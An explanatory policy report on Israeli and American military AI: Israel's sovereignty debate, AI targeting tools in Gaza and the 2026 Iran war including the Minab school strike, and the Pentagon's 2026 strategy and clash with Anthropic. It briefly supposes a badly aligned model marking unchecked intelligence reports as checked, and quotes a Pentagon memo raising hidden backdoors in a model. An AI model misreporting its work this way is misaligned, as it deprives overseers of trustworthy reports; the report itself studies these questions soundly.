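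Bracha does want new rules in one area. Israeli engineers built their reputation on systems whose behaviour they could prove in advance and whose faults they could trace. This is much harder with AI systems because they work with probabilities. The directorate is therefore developing an "Israeli Safety Card", a standard for autonomous systems. It is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bracha says no such global standard exists yet, and he wants Israel to write it. Israel has a competitive reason to regulate early, because its exporters of drones and driver-assistance systems would benefit from a standard designed around their own methods.

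### The agreements with Washington

Netanyahu and two members of Trump's cabinet signed a memorandum on energy and AI on 8 July 2025. The governments planned to study how data centres increase demand for electricity, improve their power grids, develop AI tools for cybersecurity and run pilot projects together. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *U.S. and Israel Pledge to Work Together to Unleash AI Innovation* (2025), gives no budget.

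Officials signed a broader declaration in Jerusalem on 16 January 2026. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) covers AI for healthcare, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, along with chips, robotics, space, new materials and energy. It also covers research security, which means keeping sensitive research from foreign governments that might obtain it through hacking, investment or academic partnerships. Israel's research and technology sector is to become a secure "Pax Silica node", a term the two governments did not define.

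According to its last paragraph, the statement is "an expression of intent" and creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Neither government has to spend any money, and anything that requires a change in the law must wait for legislators. Askal nevertheless said at the ceremony that work would begin immediately, with joint laboratories in Israel, according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem* (2026). The two governments would have to fund these laboratories separately.

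A non-binding statement can still help a country in later negotiations. The Innovation Authority hopes that Israel's place in Pax Silica will earn it top-tier treatment under American chip rules. Israel would probably need a regulation of its own for that, as the UAE did. In November 2026, Israel and other founding members of Pax Silica also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect AI infrastructure and sensitive technology and to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026).

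The most concrete plan is for an American technology park in southern Israel. Askal and Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed a memorandum for the site, called "Fort Foundry One", which would make chips and house AI computing. bne IntelliNews' *US to build AI park and nuclear energy facility in southern Israel* describes a 99-year lease on about 16 square kilometres. Israel would keep sovereignty over the land, while the United States would manage the site and provide most of the investment. According to Globes' *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant*, Israel also promised to process permits within 120 days, much faster than usual for a project of this size, and the park may get a nuclear reactor under American supervision. Israel would gain investment and a closer tie to its main ally, but it would give up control of the land for a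 century and leave its regulators little time to examine the project.

Members of Congress have tried to add military cooperation. The *United States-Israel Defense Partnership Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would allow joint research on military uses of AI, robotics and quantum technology, with up to $50 million a year from 2026 to 2030. The two countries would first have to agree to share costs and to negotiate rights to any inventions. Congress had not enacted the bill when the tracking database AGORA recorded its text in April 2025. Campbell (2026) reports in *Congress Is Trying to Permanently Integrate U.S. and Israeli Defense Tech* that legislators were considering a similar plan in June 2026 to combine American and Israeli work on AI and autonomous systems, and that it closely resembled a bill that had died earlier that year. Even if such a bill passes, Congress must provide the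 money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

### Different enemies

At the January ceremony, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, said that leading in technology was "essential for national security". He named Iran, Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis as threats. Helberg spoke mainly about secure supply chains for chips and AI, where the US government's chief concern is China.

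The American focus on China is clearer in the debate over a secure AI base in the Negev desert. In *America's Best Bet for a Secure AI Base Is Israel's Negev*, Doran and Riboua (2026), two analysts at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, described the plan as part of a new phase of competition with China. They called it Project Spire and argued that a base protected from Chinese spies would provide "the foundation for enduring American primacy". The State Department would not confirm the details, according to JNS's *Are Israel and the United States planning a joint AI hub*, but The Jerusalem Post confirmed that American officials were examining the idea. Project Spire closely resembles Fort Foundry One and may be another name for it.

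Israel and the United States can sign the same statement on AI even though their priorities differ. Iran and the armed groups it supports threaten Israel with missiles, drones and cyberattacks rather than competing with it to build the best model, so Israel has most to gain from AI it can use soon, including in software that helps its army choose targets. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI itself, so chip factories and protection from spies matter more to it. Cooperation is easiest where these interests overlap, as in cybersecurity. They could conflict if the United States asked Israel to give up Chinese business for the sake of a rivalry that Israel does not share.

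### Israel's ties with China

The United States has pressed Israel before to limit its dealings with China. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of its Phalcon airborne radar system to China under American pressure. In 2005 the two countries quarrelled over Israeli work on Harpy attack drones that China had already bought, and Israel then tightened its controls on arms exports. American officials later objected to Chinese investment in Israeli civilian technology and infrastructure, including a port terminal in Haifa that a Shanghai company operates. In 2019 Israel created a committee to review foreign investments.

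The research security clause of January 2026 could extend this pressure to universities and laboratories, whose partnerships with Chinese institutions may not involve weapons or sales. The clause does not name China, so Israel can accept American precautions without publicly calling an important trading partner an enemy. The Innovation Authority is more open about taking sides, saying that Israel joins technology alliances partly as a member of "a camp of liberal democracies".

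### Should Israel build its own frontier model?

In November 2026 Askal warned that foreign companies could threaten Israeli sovereignty. He said AI would run electricity, water and healthcare within five to seven years. If foreign companies controlled that AI, Israel could lose control of basic services during an international crisis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. He had American companies in mind among others, so he was treating dependence on an ally as a danger.

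The Jerusalem Post's *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article by the entrepreneur Miriam Haart, quotes Askal's conclusion: "We need to build our own frontier model." In June he had described competition over models as a matter for the great powers. Later that month the American government barred foreigners from two advanced models, which may partly explain his change of emphasis. By August the directorate was discussing an Israeli model as protection against "arbitrary decisions" to cut off access.

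Haart wants money for such a model in the 2027 state budget. She points out that Yossi Karadi, who heads Israel's cyber directorate, wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in government systems but had not been able to get access to it. She compares an Israeli model to Iron Dome, the system that shoots down rockets, which Israel chose to develop in 2007 and was using by 2011.

The comparison with Iron Dome is limited. American money paid for much of the system's expansion, so it is only a partial example of self-reliance. Its task was also narrow and fairly stable. A frontier model has to match competitors that improve every few months, so Israel would have to keep paying for new versions.

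Haart says a frontier model usually costs billions of dollars. The directorate's budget for 2026 is about $1 billion, while the five largest American technology companies expected to invest $660 billion to $690 billion that year. Israel would also need more researchers than its universities can supply, and would have to compete for them with companies that offer pay packages worth millions.

The government had earlier spent millions of shekels on a Hebrew language model, but abandoned it after ChatGPT appeared. Globes reports that Israeli start-ups with their own models have struggled, closed or found buyers, and that Anthropic was close to acquiring Decart, the most promising of them. Nadav Cohen, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, told Wrobel that Israel was unlikely to lead in general AI but could lead in physical AI within three to five years.

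An Israeli model would not end the country's dependence on the United States either, since it would still need Nvidia's chips. In August the government was even planning to build its new supercomputer abroad, where it could do so faster.

The Innovation Authority proposes a cheaper approach, "managed interdependence". Israel would keep a small computing centre for defence and secret work, subsidise private computing for start-ups and use its allies' data centres for the rest. It could run an open-weight model on its own chips to operate a water system, and no foreign company could switch that model off. This would address much of Askal's concern without the cost of training a frontier model. However, many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which would be awkward for Israel as a member of Pax Silica.

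It would not solve Karadi's problem. He wanted the best available model for finding security flaws before attackers did, and a model built with a small fraction of the American companies' money would probably not be as good as Mythos.

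## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran

Israel has no frontier model of its own, but its army has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza since 2021. The United States used AI for the same purpose in the war that it and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. In both wars, officers' case for AI was that it let them find and strike targets faster than people could alone, which is a simpler argument than the one about a race with China.

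### How a targeting system works

In military usage, the kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to destroying it. Militaries usually use AI in these steps as a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options for a human to approve. The software combines information from sources such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and informants' reports, then searches it for people or places that resemble known targets and ranks what it finds. Some systems also suggest which aircraft or missile to use. An analyst or commander then accepts or rejects each proposal.

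An autonomous weapon attacks without that last step. In practice, the difference depends on how carefully the person checks. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. It cites studies in which people kept relying on an automated result after seeing information that contradicted it.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army once worried about running out of targets. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the army created a directorate of several hundred soldiers and analysts to build a "bank" of targets before a war began. Its main AI tool is Habsora, or "the Gospel", which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. GRIP (2025) reports that the Gospel can produce up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

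These targets include tunnels and other military sites, as well as the family homes of suspected militants. Intelligence analysts quoted in the press also described "power targets", civilian structures that the army bombs to shock residents into pressuring Hamas.

A second tool, Lavender, scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a possible target. Human Rights Watch says the software starts with people the army already suspects, finds traits they share, and looks for the same traits in everyone else. The organization bases this explanation partly on a 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

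One weakness of this method is that the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from, only suspects and people the army knows little about. People can also have the traits for innocent reasons. Those mentioned in a book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023 the army told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. If Lavender treated changes of address as a sign of militancy, the evacuation would have made a great many civilians look more suspicious.

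The best-known account of Lavender in use is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks.
- The army knew that the system made mistakes in about 10 per cent of cases.
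- Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a recommendation. One source spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was male.
- The army usually bombed these people at home, at night, with their families present. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a marked person came home.

Sariel had argued in his book that people were a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Automating the search removes the bottleneck only in finding targets. To remove it in approval as well, an army has to spend less time on approval, which is what Abraham's sources described.

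### Working out the errors

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marked about 3,700, some of whom had only a loose connection to an armed group. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, so this is not a count of deaths.

A 20-second review would have caught few of these mistakes, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a civilian. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and ten people could finish in three working days.

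The error rate is ambiguous. Fortune (2024) reports it as 90 per cent accuracy, which could describe a much worse system. If a territory had 500,000 adult men, 30,000 of them militants, and the software judged 90 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag 27,000 militants and 47,000 of the 470,000 civilians. Nearly two-thirds of the people on its list would then be civilians. Abraham's sources probably meant that a tenth of the people on the list were there by mistake, but nobody outside the army can check how it measured this.

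The number of bystanders the army was prepared to kill may have mattered more than the error rate. Fortune reports that officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If 100 strikes on people from the list each killed 15 bystanders, 1,500 bystanders would die, and ten of the strikes would hit the wrong person. A perfect list would prevent those ten strikes, but the other 90 would still kill 1,350 bystanders. The real figures would have been lower because 15 was a limit, not an average, but better software still could not have prevented most of the deaths this rule allowed.

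### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the main accusations. The IDF (2024) call it "completely false" that AI selects targets on its own or that the army uses these tools to break international law. In their account, Lavender is a database that links existing intelligence about militants, and a person's presence in it is never enough to justify an attack. The procedure has several stages:

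1. The software suggests that an analyst look at a person or place.
2. The analyst examines the evidence behind the suggestion, along with any other relevant information, and decides whether the target is lawful.
3. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's decision.
4. A commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage of that particular attack against the expected harm to civilians.

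The IDF describe what their rules require, and Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so both accounts could be true. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) similarly suggested that the army designed the tools to help analysts, but that in the fury after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, analysts used them as a substitute for checking. He also noted that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews.

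Elliott's best evidence is the IDF's own statements about the pace of bombing. In the first 100 hours of the air campaign, the air force dropped 6,000 bombs on 3,600 targets, or 36 targets an hour. Elliott estimated that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time. If each target went to one lawyer and the lawyers took no breaks, they would have had about 17 minutes per target.

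Cox, a former military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of proposed targets, objected in a comment on the article that many strikes do not need a lawyer's review. He also distrusted the anonymous sources and thought a reasonable observer could conclude that the IDF used technology to obey the law more closely. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, so most strikes could have waited for a fuller review.

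Some of the 3,600 targets probably came from the bank that analysts had built before the war, which would explain the pace even if no review took only 20 seconds. But an old file on a building does not show who is inside it today. To estimate that, the army tracked more than a million mobile phones across 620 blocks of Gaza to see where people had left. This method could make an occupied block look empty. Human Rights Watch points out that phone-mast data gives only a rough location, and that many people could not charge their phones because Israel had cut Gaza's power lines.

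### American cloud companies

Israel stores and analyses some of its intelligence on computers that belong to American companies. In the best-documented case, The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Israeli unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft investigated, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of the defence ministry.

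Microsoft acted because of surveillance, not bombing. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms of service forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's files. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands, but the records could not show whether the recordings had helped anyone choose a target. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel.

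The practical effect was probably small. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting The Guardian, says Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google already supplied Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus. Noon Post, an outlet hostile to Israel, counts Nimbus as part of the infrastructure behind Israeli military operations, but that does not show that the Gospel or Lavender ran on it.

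A single company's refusal has little effect if a competitor will take the customer. But this refusal gave Israeli officials a reason to want their own computers, as the Innovation Authority's strategy shows.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon experiment in using AI to search drone footage. Google was the first AI contractor, but more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 and the company did not renew the contract. The data company Palantir now runs the system, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

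*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used Maven to combine radar signals, intercepted communications and satellite and drone images into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders could ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggested which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven did the work of eight or nine separate systems.

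Part of this depended on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, even though the Pentagon was already breaking with the company over limits on military use. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets but works alongside Maven. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, the same system recommended attacks and argued that they were legal, so a hurried reviewer would have seen only arguments in favour.

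The published figures show how fast the campaign went:

| Period | Targets struck | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Media reports, in Pigman |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | The think tank CSIS, in Pigman |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | The White House, in Klare |

The first day's pace works out to about 42 targets an hour, slightly faster than Israel's in the first 100 hours over Gaza. The average over 38 days was about 340 targets a day. These figures don't include the number of analysts who checked the targets, so they don't show how long each review took. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to draw up a target list from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

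Much less is public about how Israel chose its targets in Iran. The White House total covers only American strikes, and the IDF's account of the Gospel and Lavender is about Gaza. Israel may have used similar tools against Iran, but its record in Gaza is not evidence that it did.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

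President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. According to Bloomberg, senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

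Leaks and press investigations suggest that the military missed several chances to find the mistake:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war, but others missed the note, partly because the military's databases did not share information, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- Signs that the building was a school had been visible in satellite images for years, as The Washington Post (2026) found.
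- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, three sources told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account.
- The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg connected their absence to staff cuts.

Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent images before anyone uses it. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated images are common and that a targeter should treat them as a starting point. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

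In September 2026 the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ..." (quoted in EconoTimes). According to *UN Report* (2026), on the news site Antiwar.com, the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. This can fit with the American inquiry, because officers can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe to be military. The legal question is then whether they did enough to check what the building was. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that relying on old intelligence shows they did not take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

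### Did AI cause the strike?

The original mistake came from the military's records, not from AI. They still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and American officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error" rather than new technology.

People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg in October that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account.

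Most likely, people kept bad records, Maven turned them into a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, this account depends on anonymous sources.

Defenders of the technology can fairly point out that human planners with the same records could have made the same mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues, however, that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at a new speed and scale while leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. Even if the software adds no errors, striking more targets leads to more mistakes. If one record in a thousand is wrong, a campaign against 100 targets will probably contain no such mistake, while one against 13,000 will contain about 13. An army that strikes more targets from the same database needs to check more records,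 and Central Command seems to have checked too few.

### What speed replaced

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is a good argument for some targets. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, or fire first, which could kill people.

The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, like the school in Minab. Central Command could have looked at a recent image of the school before the war started, or left it off the first day's target list until someone had. Waiting to bomb a real naval base might have lost some surprise, but checking the target beforehand would have taken only an analyst's time.

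Some of the missing checks had causes other than AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back the office for preventing civilian harm soon after he took his post in 2025, a year before the war. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that shortly after the fighting began, he complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that interfere with winning. In securitization terms, he was presenting ordinary restraints as something the country could not safely keep in a fight for its security. Congress had created the office by law, but Hegseth could still cut it so far that, according to Bloomberg, nobody from it looked at the school.

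If Abraham's sources are right, analysts working on targets in Gaza examined the evidence less thoroughly themselves, even though the IDF's rules still required them to examine it.

### Whether faster targeting won anything

American officials credit Maven with helping to disable Iran's forces quickly and keep them from recovering. Even Craig Jones, a scholar of military law at Newcastle University and a critic of the technology, said the opening American and Israeli strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would have been "almost impossible" to carry out in the same way without AI (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*).

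These claims are mostly about speed and volume rather than success. The White House said the targets struck included more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets, but those figures do not show how many of the targets mattered or what Iran could still do afterwards. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to talk to Pigman about Maven's performance. Nobody has published a comparison with what the same forces could have done using older methods, and American air power might have overwhelmed Iran's defences anyway.

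The evidence from Gaza is no clearer. Israel struck targets faster than before, but in its account of its tools, first published eight months into the war, the IDF still describes Hamas as having tens of thousands of militants. Killing low-ranking members faster may not defeat a group that can recruit replacements.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells the system, argues more broadly that an army that shortens its kill chain from hours to seconds makes its opponent obsolete. He also argues that the West needs abilities that the rest of the world lacks. Even if the first claim is true against Iran, it is little guide to a war with China, which would have far more capable air defences and computers of its own.

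### The case for precision

Defenders also argue that AI makes attacks more precise and so protects civilians. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This is reasonable, since an analyst who sees every relevant report is less likely to misidentify a building than one who sees only a few. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but found no sign that the army corrected its model's mistakes while using it.

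An army can use the time that software saves to examine each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets. Sylvia (2025) concludes that Israel used it to attack more targets in Gaza. A critic quoted in The Washington Post says the IDF also seemed to accept more civilian deaths per strike than before, which would outweigh a modest gain in accuracy.

There is little direct evidence on accuracy. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures of about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures predate the war, and Maven has probably improved since. They also compare the software with people, whereas the defenders' claim is about people using the software. To test that claim, outsiders would need to know how often strikes hit the wrong target, and how many civilians they killed, with and without the tools. The IDF have not let outside researchers examine their systems.

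A precise weapon can still hit the wrong target if people choose the wrong one. The missiles at Minab hit the building at the coordinates officers had given them.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun to use AI to verify intelligence as well as to find targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This use is promising because software can compare thousands of old records with new images and flag the ones that no longer match. It might well have flagged the school that the database listed as a naval base. Someone would still have had to take the site off the list, and according to CNN, officials had already ignored similar warnings from people.

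## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI much faster. The six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026) also requires AI suppliers to let the military use their products for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using for classified work, refused to permit two uses. The government then gave the company a label it had previously used only for firms from hostile countries, and the two sides were still in court over it in late November.

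### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth describes military AI as a race, and once as an "AI arms race", but he never names China or any other rival, referring only to "our adversaries" and "the enemy". He says the United States is already ahead and that the race is moving fast because American companies keep releasing better models. Much of the memorandum is therefore about keeping up with domestic suppliers.

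The strategy starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to show results to the intended users.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat against opponents who use AI |
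| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that applies changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for all three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

The strategy also requires the military to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat a supplier's ability to meet that deadline as a main reason for choosing it. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes data sharing, security approvals for software, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". He wants officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

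Under the last of these orders, the department had 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that these terms would conflict with the safety rules many AI companies apply to all their customers, and suggested that some companies might have to make a separate product for the military.

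### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth tells the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough" are greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could mean at least two things here.

In AI research, alignment is how well a model does what people intend. A badly aligned model told to clear a backlog of intelligence reports might mark doubtful ones as checked. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was telling officers to use models that will sometimes do something other than what they asked.

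Elsewhere in the memorandum, though, he uses "align" in the ordinary office sense, saying that the strategy is "aligned with America's AI Action Plan". The sentence about imperfect alignment comes in a paragraph on adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant only that offices should not wait until everyone agrees. The technical meaning still seems more likely in a document about frontier models, and a supplier or test engineer would probably read it that way.

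On that reading, the comparison is too general to be right, because whether delay or error is the greater risk depends on how the model is used. If a model makes a mistake in a request for spare parts, a clerk can correct it, and getting the model a month late would not have mattered much either. But people could die if a model for missile defence arrives late, or if a model makes an error in choosing targets.

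Safety engineers usually judge each hazard separately. Under the Pentagon's long-standing system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, they rate each hazard's severity and likelihood. A more senior official must accept the risk when the combined rating is worse. Hegseth accepted the risk of imperfect alignment in advance, without saying how much risk was tolerable or for which uses.

### Which older rules still bind

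In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that the department defines what a system is for and tests it for that use. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. These principles are hard to reconcile with a general acceptance of imperfect alignment. Hegseth did not repeal them, but under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. The principles are therefore at risk wherever they conflict with it.

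Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The memorandum does not cancel these requirements, but they are department policy rather than statute. The deputy secretary could already waive the senior reviews in an urgent case, and the new board appears to have the power to waive other parts of the directive.

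Neither the directive nor any American statute bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack. "Any lawful use" therefore includes weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, provided they comply with the laws of war.

The board cannot waive duties that Congress has written into law. For example, a major weapons programme may not enter full production until it has been through operational testing, which an independent Pentagon office oversees. Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025. Congress has also begun to legislate on AI. According to *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, published by the National Defense University, both armed services committees put requirements for AI governance and model oversight into their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

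Congress wrote the testing laws for ships, aircraft and missiles. A language model that the department subscribes to and replaces every few months will rarely count as a major weapons programme, so the binding rules are weakest for the kind of AI that Hegseth wants to introduce fastest.

### How the companies changed their terms

By 2026 most leading AI companies had already relaxed their own limits on military work.

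| Company | Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cybersecurity |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Benefits from careful use by agencies with suitable legal authority |
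| Meta | November 2024 | Opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors | American open models should set the world standard, ahead of China's |
| Google | February 2025 | Dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Global competition over AI, in which democracies should lead |

Google had made its pledge after staff protested over Project Maven. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, explained dropping it by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together. That is a reason to help democratic armies, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop the whole pledge. A narrower pledge could have allowed missile defence, for example, and still ruled out other weapons.

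Google and Meta cited an AI race as part of their explanations, but OpenAI did not. All three companies also had a commercial motive. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been more involved in military work than its reputation for caution suggests. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin also writes that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

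In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, an objection that a better model might remove. His objection to surveillance, which better technology would strengthen, was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency could lawfully obtain many harmless records about a person and use a model to assemble them into a detailed account of that person's life.

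The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

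Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

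### The designations and what contractors were told

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier poses a security risk, and it restricts the supplier's use in federal work. No American company had received one before Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) names the Chinese company Huawei as the typical target.

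Hegseth relied on two laws. One, from 2011, lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar dangers from "any person". The difference in wording mattered because Anthropic is clearly a legal person, but hardly an adversary in the usual sense.

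Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

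Contractors received instructions that did not agree:

- On 27 February, Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- The formal letter, dated 3 March, had a narrower legal effect. It kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems.
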